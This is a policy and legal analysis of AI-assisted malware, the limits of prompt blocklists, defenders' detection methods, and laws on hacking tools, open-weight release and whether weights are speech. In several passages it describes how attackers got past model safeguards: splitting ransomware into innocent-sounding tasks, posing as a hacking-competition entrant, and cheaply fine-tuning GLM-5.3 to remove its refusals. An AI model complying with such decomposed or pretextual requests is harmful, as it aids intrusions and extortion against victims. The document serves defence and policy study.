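Google could act against PromptFlux because every request went through Gemini. If a hosted model's provider cancels an access key written into malware, every copy that depends on the key stops getting answers. Nobody can cut off a model this way if the attacker runs it himself. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the New York University team tested only open models partly because cloud providers would have blocked the requests and cancelled the keys or suspended the accounts.

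The attacker can put a local copy of the model on a server he controls and have the malware contact it there, so the copy doesn't have to be on the victim's computer. Raz and colleagues estimated that a complete run of their ransomware would cost only about $0.70 at the prices of a leading hosted model, and less with a small open one.

The attackers who used LameHug relied on stolen keys to access a model hosted by Hugging Face. Hugging Face could cancel the keys, but the model's weights were public, so the attackers could download it and run it elsewhere. A hosting provider can therefore restrict an attacker's use of an open-weight model only while the attacker finds its service more convenient than the alternatives.

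Even with a closed model like Gemini, an attacker who is cut off may regain access. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PromptSpy, an Android spying program whose operators can send it new Gemini keys without reinstalling it, evidently because they expected Google to cancel the old ones. Other criminals register accounts automatically and exploit free trials. The February edition (2026) describes a thriving black market in keys stolen from paying customers. A program called QuietVault, which Google has seen in real attacks, uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for passwords and other secrets. In that case the provider may have no suspicious account to close.

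The provider of a hosted model can learn a lot from an attacker's prompts. In 2025 an Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the attackers' campaign.

### Why a list of banned prompts would not work

Hash lists work for known abuse images, but if AI companies or police kept a similar list of prompts, it would catch only the exact texts on it. If a prompt contains ten words and each has two good substitutes, there are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, ways to write it, before anyone changes the word order or translates it into another language. All of these versions might get much the same result.

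Raz and colleagues never got identical code twice, even from identical prompts, so a hash of the code from one attack is little help in finding the next. This variation also makes it hard to decide which prompts belong on the list, because a prompt that fails when an official tests it may work on a later attempt.

Results also depend on the model. Raz and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger version of the same open-weight model. The larger version always wrote the encryption code correctly, but the smaller one did so in only one of eight successful runs. Most of its mistakes were minor, though a few could have left the files unrecoverable even for a victim who paid. The larger version also refused one request to display private files, but the rest of the attack went ahead without that step. A list based on tests of one model would be unreliable for another, and officials would have to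 repeat the tests whenever a developer released a new model.

The most serious difficulty is that the prompt may look harmless. Google Threat Intelligence Group found malware called HonestCue that used Gemini to write one component of an attack. Google's analysts judged the prompt "not malicious in its own right", because the code it requested had ordinary uses. Raz and colleagues divided their attack into small tasks that sounded legitimate, and the model was never given the whole plan. Software could search for prompts by meaning instead of exact wording, but it would then flag requests from people who write backup programs or manage office computers. Printers that have to recognise gun parts have the same problem.

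A provider can judge prompts better than a list can because it can look at the rest of the account's activity. Google describes a hacker linked to China who got help from Gemini by pretending to be in a hacking competition. A real competitor could have asked the same questions innocently, so the wording alone could not have shown whether the request was malicious.

### What defenders can still detect

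Malware of this kind needs a prompt and a way to reach a model, and careless authors leave both in the file. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe searching a year of VirusTotal uploads for text that looked like a prompt or an AI company's access key. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were non-malicious programs whose authors had left a key in by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The researchers then used a language model to judge which embedded prompts were malicious. This led them to MalTerminal, which may be older than LameHug.

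Investigators in this search could treat a prompt as a clue and consider it together with the rest of the file. A request to list a computer's documents is unremarkable in a search tool but much more suspicious in a program presented as an image generator, as LameHug was.

These clues will probably become less useful. Malware that uses a local model needs no commercial key, and Google reports that newer LameHug samples are better disguised. Raz and colleagues therefore recommend watching what programs do. Without knowing what the prompt said, a company can restrict which of its computers may contact AI services, monitor access to sensitive files, and plant decoy files that no legitimate program needs to open.

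### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

In February 2026 Google had not yet seen state-backed hackers gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat, but the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from basic prompting to groups of AI agents that work with little supervision. Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reports that attackers use these systems to speed up multistage break-ins. Google sees much of this activity but also sells protection against it, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) combines the warning with an advertisement for its own product.

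On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. The centre said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Many of these breaches are thought to have involved AI, but the total doesn't show how many.

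None of these reports counts malware that carries prompts, and such malware may be a small part of the increase. A law or scanner aimed at embedded prompts would miss an attacker who runs AI agents on his own servers and sends commands directly to the victim's computer, because he never puts a prompt on it.

### Laws on hacking tools

Computer-crime law has covered hacking tools for more than 20 years. It applies to programs like LameHug without much difficulty, because the prompt is part of a larger program made for crime. How it applies when somebody shares only the prompt is less clear.

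The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty that both Britain and the United States have joined, requires its members to pass certain criminal laws. Article 6 deals with the misuse of devices. The closest British law is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and American prosecutors rely mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

| | Budapest Convention, Article 6 | UK, section 3A | US, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)(A) |
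|---|---|---|---|
| Item | A device, "including a computer program", designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Any article, including "any program or data held in electronic form" | A "program, information, code, or command" |
| Conduct | Making, selling, distributing or possessing it | Making, adapting, supplying or obtaining it | Transmitting it and so causing damage |
| State of mind | Intent that someone use it for computer crime | The same intent or, for a supplier, belief that such use is likely | Knowing transmission and intent to cause damage |
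| Does a saved prompt count? | Unclear | Almost certainly | Yes, but sharing it is not enough |

The British wording is the easiest to apply, since a prompt in a text file is plainly data in electronic form. Under the Convention, a prosecutor would have to argue that a prompt is a device or a computer program. The treaty elsewhere refers to a program "suitable to cause a computer system to perform a function", and a prompt does that once somebody gives it to a model. The prosecutor could also cite Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), who argue that prompts written to hijack AI applications have become a new class of malware, which they call promptware. The defence could reply that a prompt does nothing without a model, and that courts should not stretch the word "program" to cover a sentence in ordinary English. Each country decides how to put the treaty into its own law, so the answer may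 vary.

The Convention's requirement that an item be "primarily" for crime is meant to protect tools with lawful uses, such as software that tests passwords. It would also make a prompt like HonestCue's hard to prosecute by itself, because nothing in the prompt's wording shows a criminal purpose. Britain's Section 3A avoids this problem because guilt depends on what the defendant intended or believed. A man who sends an innocent-looking prompt to a friend so that the friend can build ransomware could be guilty and face up to two years in prison. As with bomb manuals, prosecutors would need his messages or other evidence of his intent or belief.

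PromptLock shows why these laws depend on intent. Even ESET's specialists could not tell from the file who had made it or why. The New York University team made working ransomware, but tested it in an isolated environment to help defenders prepare. Article 6 does not impose liability for work such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. Section 3A has no such exception, so a researcher in Britain would have to rely on having no criminal intent. Her position would be weaker if she published a complete working tool while believing that criminals were likely to use it. Raz told CyberScoop that the team had withheld many of its materials for fear that attackers could use them, a precaution that would also reduce legal risk.

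American law focuses on attacks more than on the tools used in them. The statutory phrase "program, information, code, or command" is broad enough to cover a prompt, but the prosecutor must also prove damage, or an attempt or conspiracy to cause it. Stealing documents, as LameHug did, falls under another part of the same statute. When the United States joined the Convention, it reserved the right not to ban tools designed for damaging data or disrupting computers. Federal prosecutors therefore often charge toolmakers with helping their customers commit crimes. In 2018 a judge in Virginia sentenced Taylor Huddleston to 33 months in prison for aiding and abetting computer intrusions, after he built a remote-control program and sold it on a hackers' forum. Since 2022 the Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy is easier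 to withdraw than a statutory defence would be.

Stolen access keys may be a better target for prosecutors than prompts. Article 6 already covers passwords, access codes and "similar data" that let someone into a computer system, and American law punishes people who traffic in passwords with intent to defraud. Each key belongs to a particular customer, so a seller would struggle to explain why he had hundreds of them. The provider can also cancel stolen keys. But prosecuting sellers wouldn't stop attackers who run an open-weight model themselves.

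## Rules on releasing model weights

An attacker can run a capable model on his own machines only if its developer has released the weights or somebody has stolen them. Several governments have therefore considered regulating the release. But a base model has many uses, so a rule that keeps it from a few criminals also keeps it from hospitals, small companies and students. Legislators have mostly tried to limit this side effect by covering only the most powerful models, which they identify by how much computation went into training them.

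Rules on powerful models usually apply to those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations, such as single additions or multiplications. This is a convenient legal test because a developer can estimate the number before anyone knows what the model can do. But image models can fall far below these thresholds. Alibaba's image model cost about $628,000 to train at $2 per chip-hour. If each chip performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the training took about 4.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a two-hundredth of the higher threshold. The rules therefore mostly address cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and do little about abuse images.

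### California's SB 1047

California nearly made developers responsible for what other people did with released weights. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model and to test the model before releasing it. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass deaths from a chemical or biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

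The most disputed part of the bill applied these duties to a model's derivatives, including copies fine-tuned by other people. Suppose a company publishes a covered model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. A stranger spends $5,000 retraining it to stop refusing, and someone else uses the result to shut down a power grid. Under SB 1047, the state could have asked whether the company had taken reasonable care to prevent this. The stranger would have become the developer of a new covered model only if he had used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and spent more than $10 million.

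Opponents argued that no developer can foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose tool, and that the only safe response would be to stop publishing weights. Supporters replied that removing a model's refusals is so cheap and common that any developer can foresee it. The final text addressed some of the opponents' concerns. It required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

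Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it judged models by size and cost instead of by where people used them, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The New York University ransomware, which worked with a small open-weight model, gives some support to his second objection. But a law that covered small models would have burdened thousands of hobbyists and researchers, whom the bill's high threshold spared. Because of the veto, no court had to decide critics' First Amendment objections.

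### The export control of 2025

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department put model weights under export control for the first time, as part of a larger rule on AI chips. The control required a licence to export the weights of a closed model whose training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

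Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open one. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a customer in an unapproved country, but not to post them for the whole world. Commerce's export rules generally do not cover published information, apart from machine-ready gun files, and officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. They mainly wanted to keep the most valuable closed models away from rival governments. A company could have avoided the licence by publishing its weights, but it would have given away a product that had probably cost more than $100 million to make.

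Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the control on weights was never tested.

### European rules for open models and fine-tuners

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later.

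A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open licence gets a partial exemption. It doesn't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A licence that bars commercial use doesn't qualify.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if it gives the weights away. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. A recall of published weights would remove the official download page but not existing copies.

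Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is large. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model, and the new provider's duties cover only the modification. For a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which would cost about $4.6 million at the same chip speed and price as before. This exempts nearly everyone who adapts a model for a lawful purpose, but also nearly everyone who removes a model's safeguards, since removing them takes far less computation.

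### Marginal risk and the benefits of open release

Defenders of open release say regulation should consider marginal risk, the harm that a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed a way to assess it. A researcher first describes a specific threat, then asks how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The researcher then measures how much risk an open model adds and how easily people could defend against the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse skipped some of these steps.

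Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. OpenAI concluded that the model might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology but did not greatly advance the state of the art. This is a better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions, because it estimates what an attacker could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

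The defenders also point to what people would lose if releases were restricted. CDT argued in comments to the Commerce Department that a market with only a few closed models would give their owners too much power over what people can say and learn. If many employers or lenders relied on the same model, they might also all reject the same people. Small firms depend on free models they can adapt. Companies that build on closed models complained to CDT's researchers that frequent changes made their own products hard to keep stable. Hospitals and law firms can run an open model without sending confidential records to its developer. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

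These benefits are well established, though CDT relied partly on the history of open-source software, which is an imperfect guide. Volunteers can fix a security flaw in an open-source web server and send everyone the new version, but this doesn't work for a dangerous ability in a model, because the people who want that ability will keep the old copy.

The choice of baseline is the weak point of the marginal-risk argument. If each of ten successive open models makes an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the one before, each developer can truthfully say that its release added little, but together the ten releases make the attack about 63% more likely to succeed. Comparing an open model's abilities with a hosted one's can also mislead, because it leaves out the hosted provider's safeguards.

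### Releases that nobody can reverse

Critics of open release argue that developers can't correct a mistake after release. The UK AI Security Institute accepts many of the benefits of open models, but its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, repair a weakness in the model's protections or withdraw the model. The remaining protection is mostly refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can often undo that easily.

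The main example in 2026 was GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai abroad). In August, Zhipu said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released the weights under a permissive licence. In an analysis from Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

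An attacker can also remove the refusals permanently. According to a congressional report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. That is roughly a thousandth of what someone would have to spend to become a provider under the European guidelines if the original model had taken 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train.

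Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, as does OpenAI. Three days after Zhipu's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open models with advanced hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But the US government's testing centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks, and AISI reported that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of other recent open models.

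GLM-5.3's size is a modest obstacle to running it. It has 320 billion weights, or about 640 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a teenager can't run it on a gaming computer. A criminal group can rent suitable machines, though the rental company may keep payment records. Developers and users can also compress a model, usually with some loss of quality.

Some critics want governments to approve powerful models before release. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares this with how American regulators certify aircraft, test drugs and license nuclear reactors, but acknowledges that administrative procedures may be too slow for AI. The comparison to aircraft is also imperfect because a regulator can ground every aircraft of the same type after a crash, but could do very little after wrongly approving the release of weights. It would therefore have to be much more cautious, which would delay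 useful models as well. An American approval requirement would also not bind a developer in Beijing that published its weights on a Chinese website.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If the best open models are always some months behind the best closed ones, defenders have that long to prepare. Three organisations have estimated the delay by finding when closed models first reached the level of a given open one. AISI and the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), tested several models themselves. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI.

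| Open-weight model | Source | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | CAISI | Overall | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed since 2025, when AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months, but its size depends a good deal on the task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short exercises and nearly seven behind in a simulated attack on a company network, which requires a model to carry out a long plan.

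Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can also understate it. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code. The best closed models managed this for an average of 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders, so the result suggests a danger mainly to small, poorly protected organisations.

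GLM-5.3 arrived a few weeks later and was much stronger. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, so GLM-5.3 was about four months behind on this measure. The chairmen of two congressional committees concluded that the supposed six-month American lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. On Barry's broader index, the lead is still six to seven months, so the chairmen were probably right about building exploits but went further than the evidence supports for hacking as a whole.

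The months before an equally capable open model appears are useful if people spend them fixing weaknesses. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it gave access to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Each flaw that a software owner repairs in that time leaves attackers one fewer to exploit. But many organisations take months to install repairs, and some old equipment never gets them. The delay helps less against biological threats, because developing a vaccine or building up DNA screening usually takes longer than half a year. It does very little for people whom offenders want to depict in abuse images, because there is nothing those people can repair.

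Once an open model is released, it is often cheaper to run than closed models. A full run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models AISI compared, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

There is little evidence so far about how much harm these releases have caused. Blanco describes a 6 October article in which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and attackers who run a model themselves leave its developer no record. The committees' report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), cites press accounts of break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial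 institutions in the early autumn. The intruder reportedly used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This suggests that open models already play a part in serious crime, but the intruder might have succeeded with other tools, so the case is weak evidence of how much risk open models add.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove it. A developer could instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker who removed the refusals would get little harmful information from the model. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

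Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some of the models, they first filtered out documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in some versions they then ran a classifier on the flagged documents to avoid discarding harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

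The filtered models performed much worse on dangerous biology but as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. This is a strong result compared with the $4,400 attack on GLM-5.3. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training text, and a well-funded group might collect more.

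The main limit of filtering is that a user can supply the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model relevant passages, it could use them to answer questions it had otherwise failed. Somebody who has the right scientific papers, or who connects the model to a search engine, can therefore get around much of the filtering. A second safeguard, added after training, made this harder, but it failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model before supplying the passages. Filtering probably hinders a trained biologist less than a beginner who doesn't know which papers to look for.

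Researchers at Anthropic reported in August 2025 that filtering training data cut the part of a model's score above random guessing by 33% on questions about weapons of mass destruction. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They estimated that their largest filtered model would need 7,000 times as much computation to learn medicine as well as an unfiltered one. The method worked better as the models grew, but even the largest had under two billion weights, far fewer than GLM-5.3.

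Filtering training data suits biology because the most dangerous knowledge is in a fairly small set of specialised texts. It works less well against hacking, which depends largely on general programming skill that developers want their models to have. It is also weak against abuse images of a particular child, because an offender can add the child's likeness with an adapter.

### American law and the report on Chinese models

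As of December 2026, no federal law requires developers to get permission before publishing model weights. The White House has a seven-page voluntary framework related to reviewing models before release, but Bot Mutiny reports that the government has refused to disclose it in a freedom-of-information case. Bills to ban or pause the most advanced AI have not passed.

State laws concentrate on disclosure. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. A company that describes its tests honestly and follows its published plan can still release the weights. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's duty of care for derivatives.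 New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

These laws would not have kept GLM-5.3 from the public. Zhipu has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, but the list restricts what American companies may supply to Zhipu and doesn't stop them from downloading its models. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying American models by training on their outputs. By mid-October, the government had not put any developer on the Entity List for that reason, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

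On 20 November, Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two committees, published their report on Chinese open-weight models after spending seven months examining why American companies use them. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash makes significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. The companies adopted these models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. Over the previous year, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models.

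The weights are already public, so the chairmen focus on who may use them. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Agencies could grant a limited number of waivers.

Such a ban could reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers and protect government systems from hidden flaws, but it wouldn't keep the weights from criminals. It would also depend on the developer's nationality rather than on what the model can do. The chairmen want the government to help American companies build competing open-weight models, and The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that this help would include access to federal computers. An American model with the same hacking ability and equally weak safeguards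 would be just as useful to an attacker.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to spend $5 billion removing from American telephone networks. Their own evidence only partly supports the comparison. DoorDash told them that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses.

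A ban on use would be hard to enforce because a Chinese model can be hidden inside an American product. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a base model from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out. The chairmen therefore also recommend a standard for recording where a model came from and a list of AI components for each product. Two days before they published their report, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a milder rule that would require companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. A company could comply reliably only if its suppliers told it which models their products contained.

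## Whether prompts, fine-tunes and weights count as speech

No appeals court is known to have decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights, mainly because nobody had to comply with California's SB 1047 or the export control on closed models. Lawyers have had to argue by analogy, mostly from cases about encryption programs and social media feeds. They agree that weights are a very long list of numbers but disagree about whether publishing such a list expresses anything.

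### The case against covering weights

Rozenshtein bases his argument on how people use the files. Programmers explain ideas to each other in source code, but weights serve mainly to control how a machine responds to an input. He illustrates this with a toy model. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the few lines of code that create it, while its weights are a block of decimals that even an expert can't interpret.

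In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Doni Bloomfield and Houston law professor Peter Salib add that nobody writes weights either, since training software sets them. Leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power just to begin working out what happens inside one medium-sized model. The three apply the Supreme Court's test for conduct that communicates, which requires that a person mean to convey a particular message and that an audience would probably understand it. Posting 12 gigabytes of weights usually doesn't pass this test, whereas burning a flag at a protest does.

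*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) reaches the same conclusion and classifies sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher distinguish the weights from the programs that train and run a model. The programs are probably speech because engineers write, read and discuss them, while the weights resemble object code.

The best reply is that scientists study and share weights. In 2024 a group led by CDT and Mozilla warned the Commerce Department that export controls on publishing weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". A researcher who claims to have found a hidden flaw in a model may have to publish the weights so that others can check. But Kerr's padlock comparison is a good answer to much of this, because people can learn from an object that isn't speech. Researchers mostly exchange ideas *about* weights, in papers and diagrams. To meet the standard Judge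 Fletcher applied to cryptographers, they would need evidence that they explain things to each other *in* weights. They might have such evidence for a fine-tune that a team builds to demonstrate one flaw and publishes with its paper.

Rozenshtein allows for another exception. Someone might remove a model's refusals and post the result as a protest against AI regulation. That would express an opinion, so the First Amendment would apply. But the government would probably still win if it had a good reason unrelated to the protest, as it did against the man who burned his draft card.

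### The case for covering them

Paradis thinks it is a mistake to compare weights to code, because code gives instructions and weights are the data those instructions operate on. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, agree that models are not code, though they oppose protecting what models produce. Paradis says the data in a language model's weights represent a huge body of human writing that people selected.

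Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about state laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court wrote that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat the curation of a training set differently. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. He points out that Chinese officials check developers' training data for this reason.

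He also argues that weights can count as speech even though people can't read them. Nobody can read the marks on a CD or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable, yet a government that banned a CD for its music would face strict scrutiny. Courts protect instrumental music even though it has no literal meaning.

This is a strong objection to any rule that speech must be readable in its raw form. The comparison with a CD is weaker, because a CD player reproduces the song the musician recorded, while a model doesn't reproduce its training data. Each model in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment was trained on roughly 2.2 terabytes of text, assuming four characters per token, but its weights are only 13.8 gigabytes, about 160 times smaller. No ordinary compression shrinks text that far, so most of the wording must be gone. Paradis accepts that models abstract their data much more than compression does and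 generally don't convey particular ideas, but he replies that neither fact matters under existing doctrine.

He may be right about existing doctrine, since no court has considered anything quite like weights. But users of a social media site can see the collection the company has curated, while a person who downloads weights sees none of the training data, which the developer may well have kept secret.

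Developers have a better argument based on the choices they make about a model's behaviour. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) counts alignment objectives and guardrails among the choices that the First Amendment protects. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) describes how Anthropic's employees write a constitution setting out the values they want the Claude models to have, then train the models on it. The paper discusses this alongside *303 Creative*, in which the Supreme Court treated a designer's wedding websites as pure speech.

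A written constitution has human authors and a message, so it weakens the claim that nobody expresses anything through weights. This argument is much weaker for a developer who only wanted high scores on programming tests. It is also weak for a person who removes a model's refusals to make it useful for crime, because he is deleting the part the developer most clearly meant to express.

### How much coverage would change

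Even if weights count as speech, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein expect courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to a law that restricts a model because of what it can do. They think California's SB 1047 would have survived that scrutiny, since preventing mass deaths is plainly an important interest and the state doesn't have to choose the least restrictive method. They compare such a law to a ban on fires during a drought, which is valid even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. A state would lose if it rejected developers' safety certificates without reading them, or deliberately set a standard that no model could meet.

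The cases on copy protection support them. Corley lost although the court called his program speech. In a 2022 case that Atkinson and colleagues describe, the government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled for the government.

Paradis replies that a law on the size, training or distribution of language models would regulate pure speech directly, much as a law on the colours in a picture would. He would therefore apply strict scrutiny. He adds that the government sometimes passes even that test when national security is at stake, and that it could still regulate dangerous uses of AI.

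The fallback argument depends on separating a model's function from its expression. That was easy with DeCSS, which unlocks a DVD, but a language model's main function is to produce text. Mark and Scher acknowledge this difficulty when they compare language models with skyscrapers, whose plans are partly structural and partly artistic. Language models, they write, "are functional, but their function is expressive". If a state bans models that can explain how to grow a virus, it is objecting to certain sentences, and a judge might well call the ban content-based. The state would have a stronger case for banning models that can break into computer networks by themselves, because nobody has to read anything for the harm to occur.

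The Lawfare article also points out that the Supreme Court allows restrictions on speech that is integral to a crime. This exception would help the government act against someone who gives a model to a gang he knows is planning an attack. It is less useful against a developer who releases a general model to everyone, because the release may not yet be part of any particular crime.

Under intermediate scrutiny, a government that wanted to stop an American company from publishing a model would have to explain what the ban achieves when anyone can download GLM-5.3 from its Chinese developer. The judge in Karn's encryption case refused to consider that kind of objection. If weights are speech, a judge today would probably have to consider it, so whether they count as speech could decide some cases even under this milder test.

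Requiring developers to get approval before releasing weights would be a prior restraint if weights are speech. Mark and Scher think a licensing system with proper procedures would probably survive. They are much less confident that a law making AI research secret would survive, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Atkinson and colleagues warn that, if the First Amendment protects models, even a licensing system might need an exceptionally persuasive justification.

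### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

A separate dispute concerns model outputs. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, considers each possible speaker and rules them all out. The model has no constitutional rights. Its developer built it to generate almost any statement, including ones the developer has never thought of or would reject. The user usually asks a question to get something new, and the answer is no more the user's speech than a human's reply would be. A company has speech rights only through the people who make it up, so it can't acquire a right in the output that none of them has.

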